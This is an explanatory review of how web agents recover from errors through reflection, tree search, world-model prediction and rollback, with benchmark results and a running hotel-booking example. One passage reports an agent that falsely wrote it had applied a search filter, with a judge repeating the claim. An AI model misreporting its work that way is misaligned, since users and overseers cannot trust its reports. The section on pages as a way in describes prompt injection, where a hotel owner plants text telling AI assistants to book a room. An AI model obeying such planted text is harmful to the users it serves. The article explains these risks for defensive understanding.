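# Reflection, Branching and Rollback in Web Agents: Effects on Reliability and Security

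## How a web agent works and why one wrong step matters

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a web browser on a user's behalf. It reads a page, chooses an action such as clicking a link or filling in a field, reads the resulting page, and continues until it considers the task done. Typical tasks include looking up a price, updating a customer record, and booking a trip. Web agents make mistakes, and because each action determines which page comes next, a small mistake near the start can ruin the rest of the task. Researchers have therefore built procedures that let an agent recover by reviewing its own reasoning, comparing several actions before taking one, or returning to an earlier state. These procedures also affect security, because the agent works from pages written by strangers, some of whom may want to misuse it.

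Even the best agents often fail. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested current agents on 300 tasks across 20 web applications. The two best, OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks.

### The loop of observation, thought and action

At each step the agent receives an observation, writes some reasoning and issues an action. The observation is a rendering of the current page, usually in one of two forms. The first is the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page meant for assistive software such as screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a cut-down version of the page's full element tree that keeps the elements that matter for display and gives each one's role (such as link or button), text and properties. Each element also has a number, so an agent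 can tick the checkbox numbered 27 by answering "click 27".

The other form is a screenshot. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around each clickable element in the image, so the model can refer to elements in the same way. A tree leaves out pictures and most of the layout, which a screenshot keeps. But dense text is hard to read in a screenshot, and He and colleagues blame this for their agent's weaker performance on text-heavy sites. WebArena-Pro supplies both a tree and a screenshot.

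Before acting, the model writes a chain of thought, which is text in which it reasons about what it sees and what to do. It then chooses an action. In *WEBCOT* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the options are click, type, scroll, go back, restart (return to the first page) and stop. When the agent stops, it gives its final answer, or "N/A" if it concludes the task is impossible. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt.

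Trajectories get long, and models do worse when old pages fill their input, so agents shorten the history. He and colleagues keep every earlier thought and action but only the three most recent observations. Hu and colleagues do the same with an adjustable number of observations, arguing that the thoughts and actions already hold a compressed record of the pages.

Suppose the agent writes at step 5 that it has set the right filter. By step 10, the page that could confirm or refute that claim has dropped out of the input, but the claim is still there. Agents that summarise their history can also lose safety constraints. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that tuning a compression policy to keep task-relevant information does nothing to preserve constraints that never come up until the agent violates them.

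### The formal model

Papers on web agents commonly describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines to include the databases behind the website as well as the current page. The process is "partially observable" because the agent sees only part of the state, the observation $o_t$. For example, a booking page may show two rooms left without showing that another customer is paying for one of them. The agent's action $a_t$ moves the environment to a new state, and a reward function scores the attempt.

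Hu and colleagues treat the agent's choice as a random draw, in which a given pair of thought and action has the probability

$$\pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid I, q, h_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t})$$

Here $h_t$ is the chain of thought at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible output a probability, and $\theta$ is the model's learned weights. The vertical bar means "given", and the model conditions on everything to its right: the system instructions $I$, the user's request $q$, all earlier thoughts and actions ($h_{1:t-1}$ and $a_{1:t-1}$), and all observations so far ($o_{1:t}$). A shortened history keeps only the latest few observations from $o_{1:t}$ and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

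The model also assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. That is reasonable for a website running on a researcher's own server, but pages on the live web change between visits, and Hu and colleagues note that real sites vary in behaviour, speed and accessibility.

### One wrong filter

Take a user who wants the cheapest refundable hotel room in Lisbon for the night of 14 November, and asks the agent to hold it, meaning to place a reservation in the user's name at the quoted price. A clean run might go like this:

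1. Open a booking site.
2. Enter the city.
3. Enter the date.
4. Run the search.
5. Tick the "free cancellation" filter.
6. Sort by price.
7. Open the first hotel.
8. Scroll to its list of rooms.
9. Select the cheapest room.
10. Fill in the guest's name.
11. Press the button that places the hold.
12. Stop and report the result.

Suppose instead that at step 5 the agent ticks "free breakfast", one line above the box it should have ticked. The page reloads with a shorter list of hotels, just as it would have after the correct click. Sorting by price brings up the cheapest room with breakfast. The agent opens that hotel, selects the room, fills in the name and places the hold. Each of these steps is sensible given the list on the page. The user gets a non-refundable room and a message that the task is complete.

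How hard the mistake is to fix depends on when the agent notices it. Right after step 5, the agent can fix it with two clicks. At step 8, where the room's conditions mention no refund, the agent has to return to the results, change the filter and sort again. After step 11, the hotel has recorded a reservation. Placing the hold is an irreversible action, meaning that going back in the browser cannot undo its effect outside the agent. Payments and sent messages are the usual examples. The site may offer a cancellation form, but using it is a new action that has its own terms and can also go wrong.

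The example is fairly realistic. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people judge six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. The best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%, and filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of its failures, even though it routinely rechecked the task's requirements and corrected filters on its own. Newer agents may fail in other proportions.

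*DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark of shopping tasks, documents both a wrong step and a failure to backtrack. In one run, an agent clicked the "Go" button beside the price boxes without restricting prices to the range the user wanted. In another, an agent found that a product lacked the required warranty but kept scrolling down the same page instead of returning to the results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a missing filter among the small early errors that spread through later steps. It describes the typical outcome as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong", which makes such errors hard to catch from the final answer alone.

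### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this formula when reasoning about long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At 95% per step, the agent completes the twelve-step hotel task 54% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time.

Twenty steps is a plausible length for an agent's task. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, in which annotators needed an average of 8.4 steps per task. In tests by Xue and colleagues, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as humans.

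If the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its effective accuracy per step becomes $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, that is 0.99, and all twenty steps succeed about 82% of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

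The basic argument for recovery mechanisms is that repairing four in five errors has the same effect as using a model that makes one fifth as many. With either change, success drops to one half at a task length of about 69 steps instead of about 14.

The numbers are based on the assumptions that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that every uncaught error makes the task fail, and that a repair is always complete and adds no steps that could themselves fail. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the numbers should not be taken as predictions.

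Errors at different steps may not be independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and integers and asked them to keep a running sum, specifying which words to look up at each turn. They then altered the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. If this carries over to web agents, an agent could repair an error and still be more likely to make another because the first error stays in its history. That remains a guess, since adding integers is very different from a web task such as booking a hotel.

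*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that success rates fall faster with task length than a constant error rate predicts, because agents are poor at detecting early errors and rolling them back. This explanation seems incomplete because the $p^t$ formula already assumes that agents never recover from errors. A steeper fall needs another cause, such as early errors making later ones more likely.

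The assumption that every uncaught error is fatal is, by contrast, too pessimistic, since many slips, such as scrolling too far, are harmless. Failure also doesn't always come from a single decisive error. In three of the agents that Xue and colleagues studied, failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, partly because the agents kept repeating actions. The third assumption, that repair is complete, is false once the agent has placed the wrong hold. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and argues that long runs tend to either go fine or fail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

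### Three ways to recover

Reflection means reviewing past steps, finding what went wrong and using that to decide what to do next. For example, the agent reads "non-refundable" at step 8 and works out that it ticked the wrong box. Reflection is often paired with lookahead, which means reasoning about what later steps will need before taking the current one.

In branching, the agent proposes several actions at one point and chooses among them by their expected or observed results. It often uses a value function, a model that scores a state or action by how likely it is to lead to success.

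Rollback, which some papers call backtracking, means returning to an earlier state and continuing from there. The agent either uses the browser's back button or restores a checkpoint, which is a stored record of that state.

Reflection, branching and rollback can all run as extra software around the model. They can also be built into the model through distillation, which means training it on the output of a stronger model or a more compute-intensive procedure. Hu and colleagues did this with written-out examples of all three.

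### How researchers measure success

The standard measure is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes according to the benchmark's own judge. That judge may be a person, a program that inspects the website's data, or an evaluator, a model that reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it met the user's goal. Four benchmarks come up again and again:

- **WebVoyager**, which shares its name with the agent of He and colleagues, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, among them the hotel site Booking.
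- **Mind2Web-Live** has 542 tasks on live websites and checks 2,439 "key nodes", steps that any successful route must pass through.
- **WebArena** has 812 tasks on self-hosted working copies of familiar kinds of site, such as a shop and a forum, which researchers can reset to a fixed starting state.
- **VisualWebArena**, by Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, has 910 tasks on three self-hosted sites, all of which require understanding what is in the images.

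Success rates on these benchmarks can't be compared directly. WebVoyager in particular is easy. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it every time.

### The page as evidence and as a way in

The errors described so far are accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately. In prompt injection, someone tries to divert the agent from the user's goal by planting instructions in content it reads. A hotel owner could add a line to a room description telling AI assistants that this is the only refundable room in the city and that they must book it at once. A guest could put the same line in a review.

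The price and the cancellation terms appear only on the hotel's page, so the agent has to read text that may also contain an attack. The instructions $I$, the user's request $q$ and the observations all appear to the right of the bar in the policy formula, which gives the user's request no more authority than a sentence in a room description. Any such ranking has to come from the model's training or from software around it. Shortening the history may make matters worse, because a planted claim that the agent repeats in its own chain of thought stays in the input after the page itself has been removed.

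Compounding errors also help attackers. An attacker who gets the agent to tick the wrong filter at step 5 doesn't need to interfere again. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, treats error amplification as a security risk in its own right, because an early disturbance changes the state on which all the agent's later decisions are based.

Researchers measure this exposure with the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A low rate can mean the agent resisted the attack or lacked the skill to carry out the attacker's request, so readers need to consider it alongside the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks.

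## Reflection: how an agent finds and explains its own errors

An agent that has ticked the wrong hotel filter recovers only if some signal prompts it to review its earlier actions. Reflection can happen within an attempt, while the agent is still on the booking site, or between attempts, after it has finished or given up.

### From a signal to a changed decision

The error signals that take the least compute come from software that compares the latest action and page with earlier ones. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, use repeated actions, steps with no effect, and cycles in which the agent returns to the same state. Their system passes these signals to a reviewer, a language model that also reads the trajectory so far. The reviewer runs when the agent asks for a review or after a certain number of steps. The scheduled reviews are meant to catch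 errors that the agent doesn't notice.

None of these signals would catch the hotel mistake, because ticking "free breakfast" changes the page and the agent never repeats itself. To catch it, the agent has to check the page against the task, for instance by comparing the active filters with the user's request.

The agent writes its diagnosis as text, such as "I ticked free breakfast instead of free cancellation, so this list includes non-refundable rooms." This text becomes part of the input for the next action, while the model's weights stay the same. The old input also remains, and Yu and colleagues point out that it can contradict the correction.

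### Reflexion: carrying a lesson into the next attempt

The best-known procedure for reflection between attempts comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It runs as follows:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often only as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
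4. The software stores this text in a memory that usually holds the last one to three reflections.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the memory in its input.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-only simulation. One evaluator was a simple rule that triggered reflection if the agent repeated an action more than three times with the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent solved 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of retrying. An agent that started over without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

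In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. This diagnosis seems wrong, since the agent had already seen the lamp and lost track of it. But the agent also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded.

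Of the tests Shinn and colleagues ran, the closest to a web agent's work was WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped after four rounds on 100 tasks because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't useful. Their explanation was that the task required varied exploration, as the shop's search engine handled ambiguous queries poorly.

A programming experiment measured the effects of written reflection and test feedback separately. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% when it wrote and ran its own tests and then reflected on the failures. With tests but no written reflection, it still solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it.

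### Self-criticism without outside feedback

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) uses no outside feedback. One model writes an answer, criticises it, revises it to address the criticism, and repeats. This is a reasonable way to make a paragraph more cheerful, because the paragraph contains everything needed to judge its tone. It is less clear why a model that got a sum wrong would correct it on a second look.

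Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They asked each model to answer, then review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer correct | After two rounds without feedback | With the answer key |
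|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The gains with the key are not good evidence of self-correction, because the key prevents the model from abandoning a right answer. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one option.

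Huang and colleagues also questioned Self-Refine's results. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a test of writing under constraints, but its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

They list Reflexion among the methods that depend on an answer key. That is true of its question-answering experiments, in which the software compared each answer with the correct one before deciding whether to retry, but not of the AlfWorld rule or the self-written tests. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general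 tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after fine-tuning on large amounts of data, and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers break down into parts.

The last exception may help web agents. The hotel request breaks down into a city, a date, a cancellation policy and a price, and the agent can check most of these separately if the page shows them.

### Do newer models change the finding?

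These experiments used models from 2023, before the arrival of "thinking" models, also called reasoning models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at whether models fail to correct an error because they can't or because they don't try. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model still reached the right result:

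$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's text})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's text but only 20% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

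Tsui traces this to training data. In common fine-tuning datasets for non-reasoning models, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that "thinking" models did not do worse when their own history contained errors.

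Planted errors may make the problem look easier than it is, though. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes but attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So reasoning training probably makes a model much more likely to recheck its work, but that doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the error. None of these experiments involved a browser.

Developers can also train an agent to reflect. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WebSeer* for an agent that answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. To create training examples, they had one model propose an answer and then, under a different prompt, check it using the same search tools. They kept a check only if its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" matched the answer key, and let the process continue until the model had found and confirmed the right answer. The resulting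 trajectories include wrong answers, justified rejections of those answers and successful second tries.

After fine-tuning on these trajectories, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it could submit up to 20 answers per question. After each submission, it received feedback on how closely its answer matched the correct one. The reward shrank with every submission, which penalized guessing. In testing, the model could submit only one answer. The answer key was available only in training, which largely avoids Huang and colleagues' objection.

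The trained 14-billion-parameter agent answered 72.3% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents, and 90.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Before this training, the same model with web search scored 67.9% and 85.7%. In a separate comparison, allowing repeated submissions during training led to scores about three points higher than allowing only one.

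The effect of fine-tuning on the reflection examples depended heavily on model size. It made a 7-billion-parameter model worse on both tests, even though the model used its tools about three times as often. WebSeer's agent only searches and reads, so a mistake wastes some time but doesn't have lasting effects such as an unwanted reservation.

### What a browser reveals

A browser gives an agent better feedback than the model's own assessment does. It shows whether the page changed, which boxes are ticked, how many results remain and whether the site rejected a date. After step 11 of the hotel task, it shows a confirmation with the hotel's name, the price and perhaps the cancellation terms.

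A browser shows the agent whether an action went through, but not whether the agent has done what the user wanted. The site confirms a hold on a non-refundable room the same way it confirms a hold on a refundable one, and it doesn't show that a cheaper refundable room was on a list the agent never opened. The agent is like a programmer who can see that the code ran but has no tests to check whether the output is right.

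### Evaluators and their mistakes

To fill this gap, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge finished attempts on WebArena. The evaluator read the user's request, the list of actions and only the final screenshot, since earlier screenshots hadn't improved its judgement, and then labelled the attempt a success or failure. After a failure, the agent wrote its own reflection and tried again, up to three times. The evaluator also produced an explanation, but the agent never saw it.

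The agent ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and completed 15.6% of tasks without retries. In the retry experiment, the strongest evaluator raised this to about 20%, a 29% relative gain from a low base.

The best evaluator agreed with WebArena's own checks on 82.1% of attempts. Because the success rate was only 15.6%, an evaluator that rejected every attempt would have agreed slightly more often, about 84% of the time, but would have been useless for deciding when to stop.

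WebArena's checks are also imperfect. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks, and found that the benchmarks' fixed rules recognised only 55.9% of the trajectories the experts judged successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

Lù and colleagues then tested 12 language-model judges against the experts. None reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted had failed. The judges tended to accept the agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The same could easily happen in the hotel example if the agent wrongly writes that it has ticked "free cancellation".

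The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of successes. Suppose an agent attempts the hotel task 100 times and gets 40 right, and a judge with the same precision and recall evaluates the results:

| Room the agent held | Verdict | Attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | Success | 33 | The agent stops, as it should |
| Refundable | Failure (false alarm) | 7 | The agent tries again and may place a second hold |
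| Non-refundable | Success (missed error) | 14 | The user gets the wrong room and a report that all is well |
| Non-refundable | Failure | 46 | The agent tries again, but the first hold remains |

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed errors are worse. Shinn and colleagues prefer false alarms, because a programming agent can look at the failed test, decide that the test is wrong and keep its code. Pan and colleagues found that false alarms did more damage, because their web agent had to redo the whole task and nearly always failed the second time. Both views are plausible in their own setting, because which mistake is worse depends on whether the agent can keep a good result while it reconsiders. If an agent on a booking site retries after a false alarm, its first hold may still be in place, and a second one could cost the user money.

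Judges were even worse at spotting side effects, meaning unnecessary actions with possible unintended consequences. When a judge using GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. When given both the page's text and a screenshot, that judge found only 17% of the cases in which an agent was stuck in a loop. Simple software that compares actions seems better suited to detecting loops.

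More recent evaluators may be better. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for agents that operate graphical interfaces, a language-model verifier agreed with human judges on 87 of 100 trajectories (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). Lù and colleagues measured precision rather than agreement, so the results aren't directly comparable.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an evaluator that judges the process and the outcome separately. This distinction is useful for reflection because an agent that did everything right shouldn't conclude that its method was wrong if the last refundable room sold out. The evaluator took about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts to build. Its developers also recorded how often human annotators changed their labels after seeing its verdict, which is sensible because a convincing explanation can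 sway people even when it is wrong. Attackers can also exploit evaluators by planting text for them to read.

### What advice cannot undo

Reflection changes only the text that the agent reads, even when the agent correctly identifies and explains its error. Yu and colleagues criticize Reflexion, Self-Refine and similar methods for adding advice to the context without undoing the wrong action's effects on the environment. Their own system combines reflection with rollback.

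Reflexion's experiments don't show what happens when a failed attempt leaves changes behind, because the environment resets before each new attempt. A researcher can also reset a self-hosted copy of a shop, but a user can't reset a real hotel's booking system. Suppose an agent ticks the wrong filter and reserves the wrong room. If it notices the mistake and starts again with the advice "tick free cancellation, not free breakfast", it may find the right room and make a second reservation while the first is still active. The reflection therefore also needs to record what the agent has already changed on the site, so that the next attempt can start by trying to cancel the first reservation.

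## Branching: how an agent compares actions before committing to one

Reflection begins after a mistake, when the agent may already have reserved the wrong hotel room. An agent that branches tries to catch the mistake earlier by comparing several actions before committing to one. To learn where an action leads, the agent can try it in the browser or have a model predict the resulting page. Trying the action shows what the site actually does, but it takes time and may change something the agent can't undo. Predicting the result doesn't affect the site, but the prediction may be wrong.

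### Searching in the browser itself

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a search procedure that runs around an ordinary web agent without retraining it. It treats a website as a tree, in which the current page is the root and each possible action is a branch leading to another page. The software keeps a queue of pages to examine and repeats these steps:

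1. It takes the highest-ranked page from the queue. At the start, this is simply the current page.
2. A value function, here GPT-4o with its own prompt, reads the task and the screenshots so far. It rates the page 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on track and 0 if it has failed. The model gives 20 ratings, and the software averages them.
3. If the average reaches a set threshold, or the search has scored 20 pages, the search stops and the agent goes to the best page found.
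4. Otherwise, the agent's model suggests a next action 20 times, and the software keeps the five most frequent suggestions.
5. The agent carries out each of the five in the browser. The software adds the resulting pages to the queue, ranked by the score of the page they came from.

The search looks at most five actions ahead. To switch branches, the software resets the website and replays the actions that lead to the target page, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position.

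Looking several actions ahead helps with the hotel mistake. Right after the click, a value function could easily rate the breakfast list and the correct list 0.5 each. A search that continues for three more actions reaches the room's conditions, so it can give that page a low score and go back to try the other filter.

Search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. These scores date from 2024 and are low by current standards. With or without search, the agent could take at most five actions per task. Raising that limit to 30 without adding search increased its success rate on VisualWebArena only to 19.8%, so extra steps alone helped little.

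Koh and colleagues also tested different search settings on a sample of 200 tasks. Success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent compared five actions one step ahead, and to 37.0% when it looked up to five steps ahead. More than half of the gain came from looking one step ahead. When the agent instead ran several complete attempts and used the same value function to choose among them, success levelled off at about 30%.

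The main drawback of search is the number of model calls. It can take up to 20 times as many as acting directly, because the software may examine 20 pages before the agent commits to an action.

### Giving neglected branches a chance

This procedure always continues from the page with the highest score. If the value function overrates one page, the search can waste much of its budget there. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go, also favours branches it has rarely visited. It commonly ranks a state $s$ by the formula

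$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

$V(s)$ is the average value of the attempts that passed through $s$, and $N(s)$ and $N(p)$ are the numbers of visits to $s$ and to the state before it, $p$. The weight $w$ determines how strongly the search favours less-visited branches.

Suppose the search has visited the hotel results page ten times. It followed "free breakfast" eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and "free cancellation" twice, with an average of 0.4. With $w = 1$, the formula gives about 1.14 for breakfast and 1.47 for cancellation, so the search tries cancellation next despite its lower average.

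*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines this method with reflection. The software uses the formula to select a branch, has the model propose several actions, tries them and scores the resulting states. It continues until the attempt ends, then uses the outcome to update the value of every state on that path. Each new state's score combines the model's own rating with how often the model suggested the same action. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection for later attempts, as in Reflexion.

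Tree search was tested with GPT-3.5 on 50 requests in WebShop, the simulated shop where Reflexion had stalled. The agent fulfilled 28% of the requests when acting step by step, 32% when taking the best of 30 attempts, and 38% when using tree search with the same number of attempts. The difference between 28% and 38% is only five requests, so it is weak evidence.

The simulated shop in the experiment also scored each finished purchase, and the search used those scores to guide later attempts. A real shop wouldn't provide such scores, and 30 attempts could place 30 orders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agent can return to earlier states, which not every environment allows.

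In *EXACT*, Yu and colleagues introduced reflective Monte Carlo tree search, which carries lessons from one task to the next. After a task, the software looks for the actions it misjudged most, using the difference

$$\text{error}(a_t) = |V(o_{t+1}) - Q(o_t, a_t)|$$

$V$ is the value function's estimate for the page the action led to, and $Q$ is the value the search gave the action after exploring what followed. For each large error, the model predicts what the action should have done, compares this with the page that appeared, and writes a reflection. The software retrieves these reflections when a later task and page resemble the earlier ones.

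They also replaced the single rating with a debate. They used one model call to argue that the current page is promising, another to argue that it isn't, and a third to decide. The next table gives their results with GPT-4o on the three VisualWebArena sites, including the number of tokens used (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| Method | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Tokens, relative to no search |
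|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1 |
| Best-first search of Koh and colleagues | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 4.2 to 5.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 7.2 to 9.5 |
| Reflective version with debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 7.4 to 10.1 |

Plain Monte Carlo tree search used far more tokens than best-first search and did slightly worse on the shopping site. Debate helped most on tasks that take a person ten or more steps, where it raised success from 19.9% to 23.6%. On the easiest tasks, it lowered success from 50.7% to 49.3%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the agent trying to avoid problems that didn't exist. The stored reflections probably help most on sites that an agent uses often, since an agent booking one hotel on an unfamiliar site has few relevant lessons to retrieve.

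### Predicting the result instead

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, replaced the trials with predictions. Their system, WebDreamer, uses a world model, which predicts how an action will change the environment. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes several actions for the current page.
2. A second prompt removes those that are unlikely to help.
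3. The world model describes in words what each remaining action would change. It can also imagine a further action and its result, up to a set number of steps called the horizon.
4. A value function rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The software averages over several predictions and ratings.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, observes the real page and starts again.

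The choice of action can be written as

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

$A'_t$ is the set of candidates left after the second step, $\text{sim}(o_t, a)$ is the predicted result of taking action $a$ on the current page, and $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest score.

Take the hotel task at step 5, with three candidates and three ratings for each. The predictions and scores here are made up:

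| Candidate action | Predicted result | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick "free cancellation" | The list shrinks to hotels with refundable rooms | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Tick "free breakfast" | The list shrinks to hotels that include breakfast | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.17 |
| Sort by price | The cheapest hotels move to the top | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 |

The agent ticks "free cancellation", and only this action reaches the site. Writing out the predictions makes the wrong filter easier to spot, because its description mentions breakfast but the user asked for a refund.

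WebDreamer with GPT-4o completed 23.6% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted directly and 26.2% for tree search. It also worked on live websites, where Gu and colleagues couldn't run tree search because they had no way to reset the sites. Success rose from 26% to 37% on 100 live tasks from Xue and colleagues' benchmark, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live.

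Simulation was much faster than search. On the classifieds site, a task took 68 seconds without branching, 184 seconds with WebDreamer and 749 seconds with tree search. But simulation still multiplies the number of model calls. With three candidates, choosing each action takes at least eight calls: one to propose, one to filter, three to predict and three to rate. Hu and colleagues considered this overhead large enough to justify training the model to compare actions in a single chain of thought.

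In its main experiments, WebDreamer predicted only one step ahead. Predicting two or three steps ahead still beat acting directly, but by less. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page wouldn't offer, and after a few of these every branch seemed likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues nevertheless used two-step predictions when they generated training examples with this method. In the hotel example, a short horizon means WebDreamer has to recognise the wrong filter from its description, because it can't rely on reaching the room's conditions three actions later, as a search in the browser could.

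### Training a model to tell outcomes apart

A world model can accurately describe the result of each action without helping the agent choose between them. If it correctly predicts that each of two filters will "update the list of hotels", the value function has no basis for scoring one above the other. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by training a model to describe how the results of different actions differ.

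The researchers collected 7,730 decision points from WebArena sites where earlier agents had taken different actions from the same page. The world model predicts the result of one action. A judge then compares the prediction with two real pages, one produced by that action and one by an alternative, and has to match the prediction to the right page. The world model earns a reward when the judge matches correctly.

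On decision points held out from training, the judge matched the new model's predictions correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's specially trained world model and 49.4% for GPT-4o, which is no better than chance. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole next page scored 47.8%. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so the important change can get lost when a model reproduces the whole page.

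GPT-4o's poor score is hard to reconcile with WebDreamer's gains, since WebDreamer got its best results with GPT-4o as the world model. Differences between the experiments may explain this, as they used different prompts and WebDreamer worked from screenshots. It is also possible, though this is a guess, that writing out a prediction leads the value function to account for consequences even if the details don't match the real page.

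The researchers then tested the new world model in a complete agent on WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of WebArena. GPT-4o completed 13.94% of tasks when it proposed one action per step, 21.82% when it chose among five, and 28.48% when it also had the new model's predictions. About half of the total gain came from comparing actions without predictions. Gu and colleagues had found that comparison alone helped only a little, so how much it helps seems to depend on the setup.

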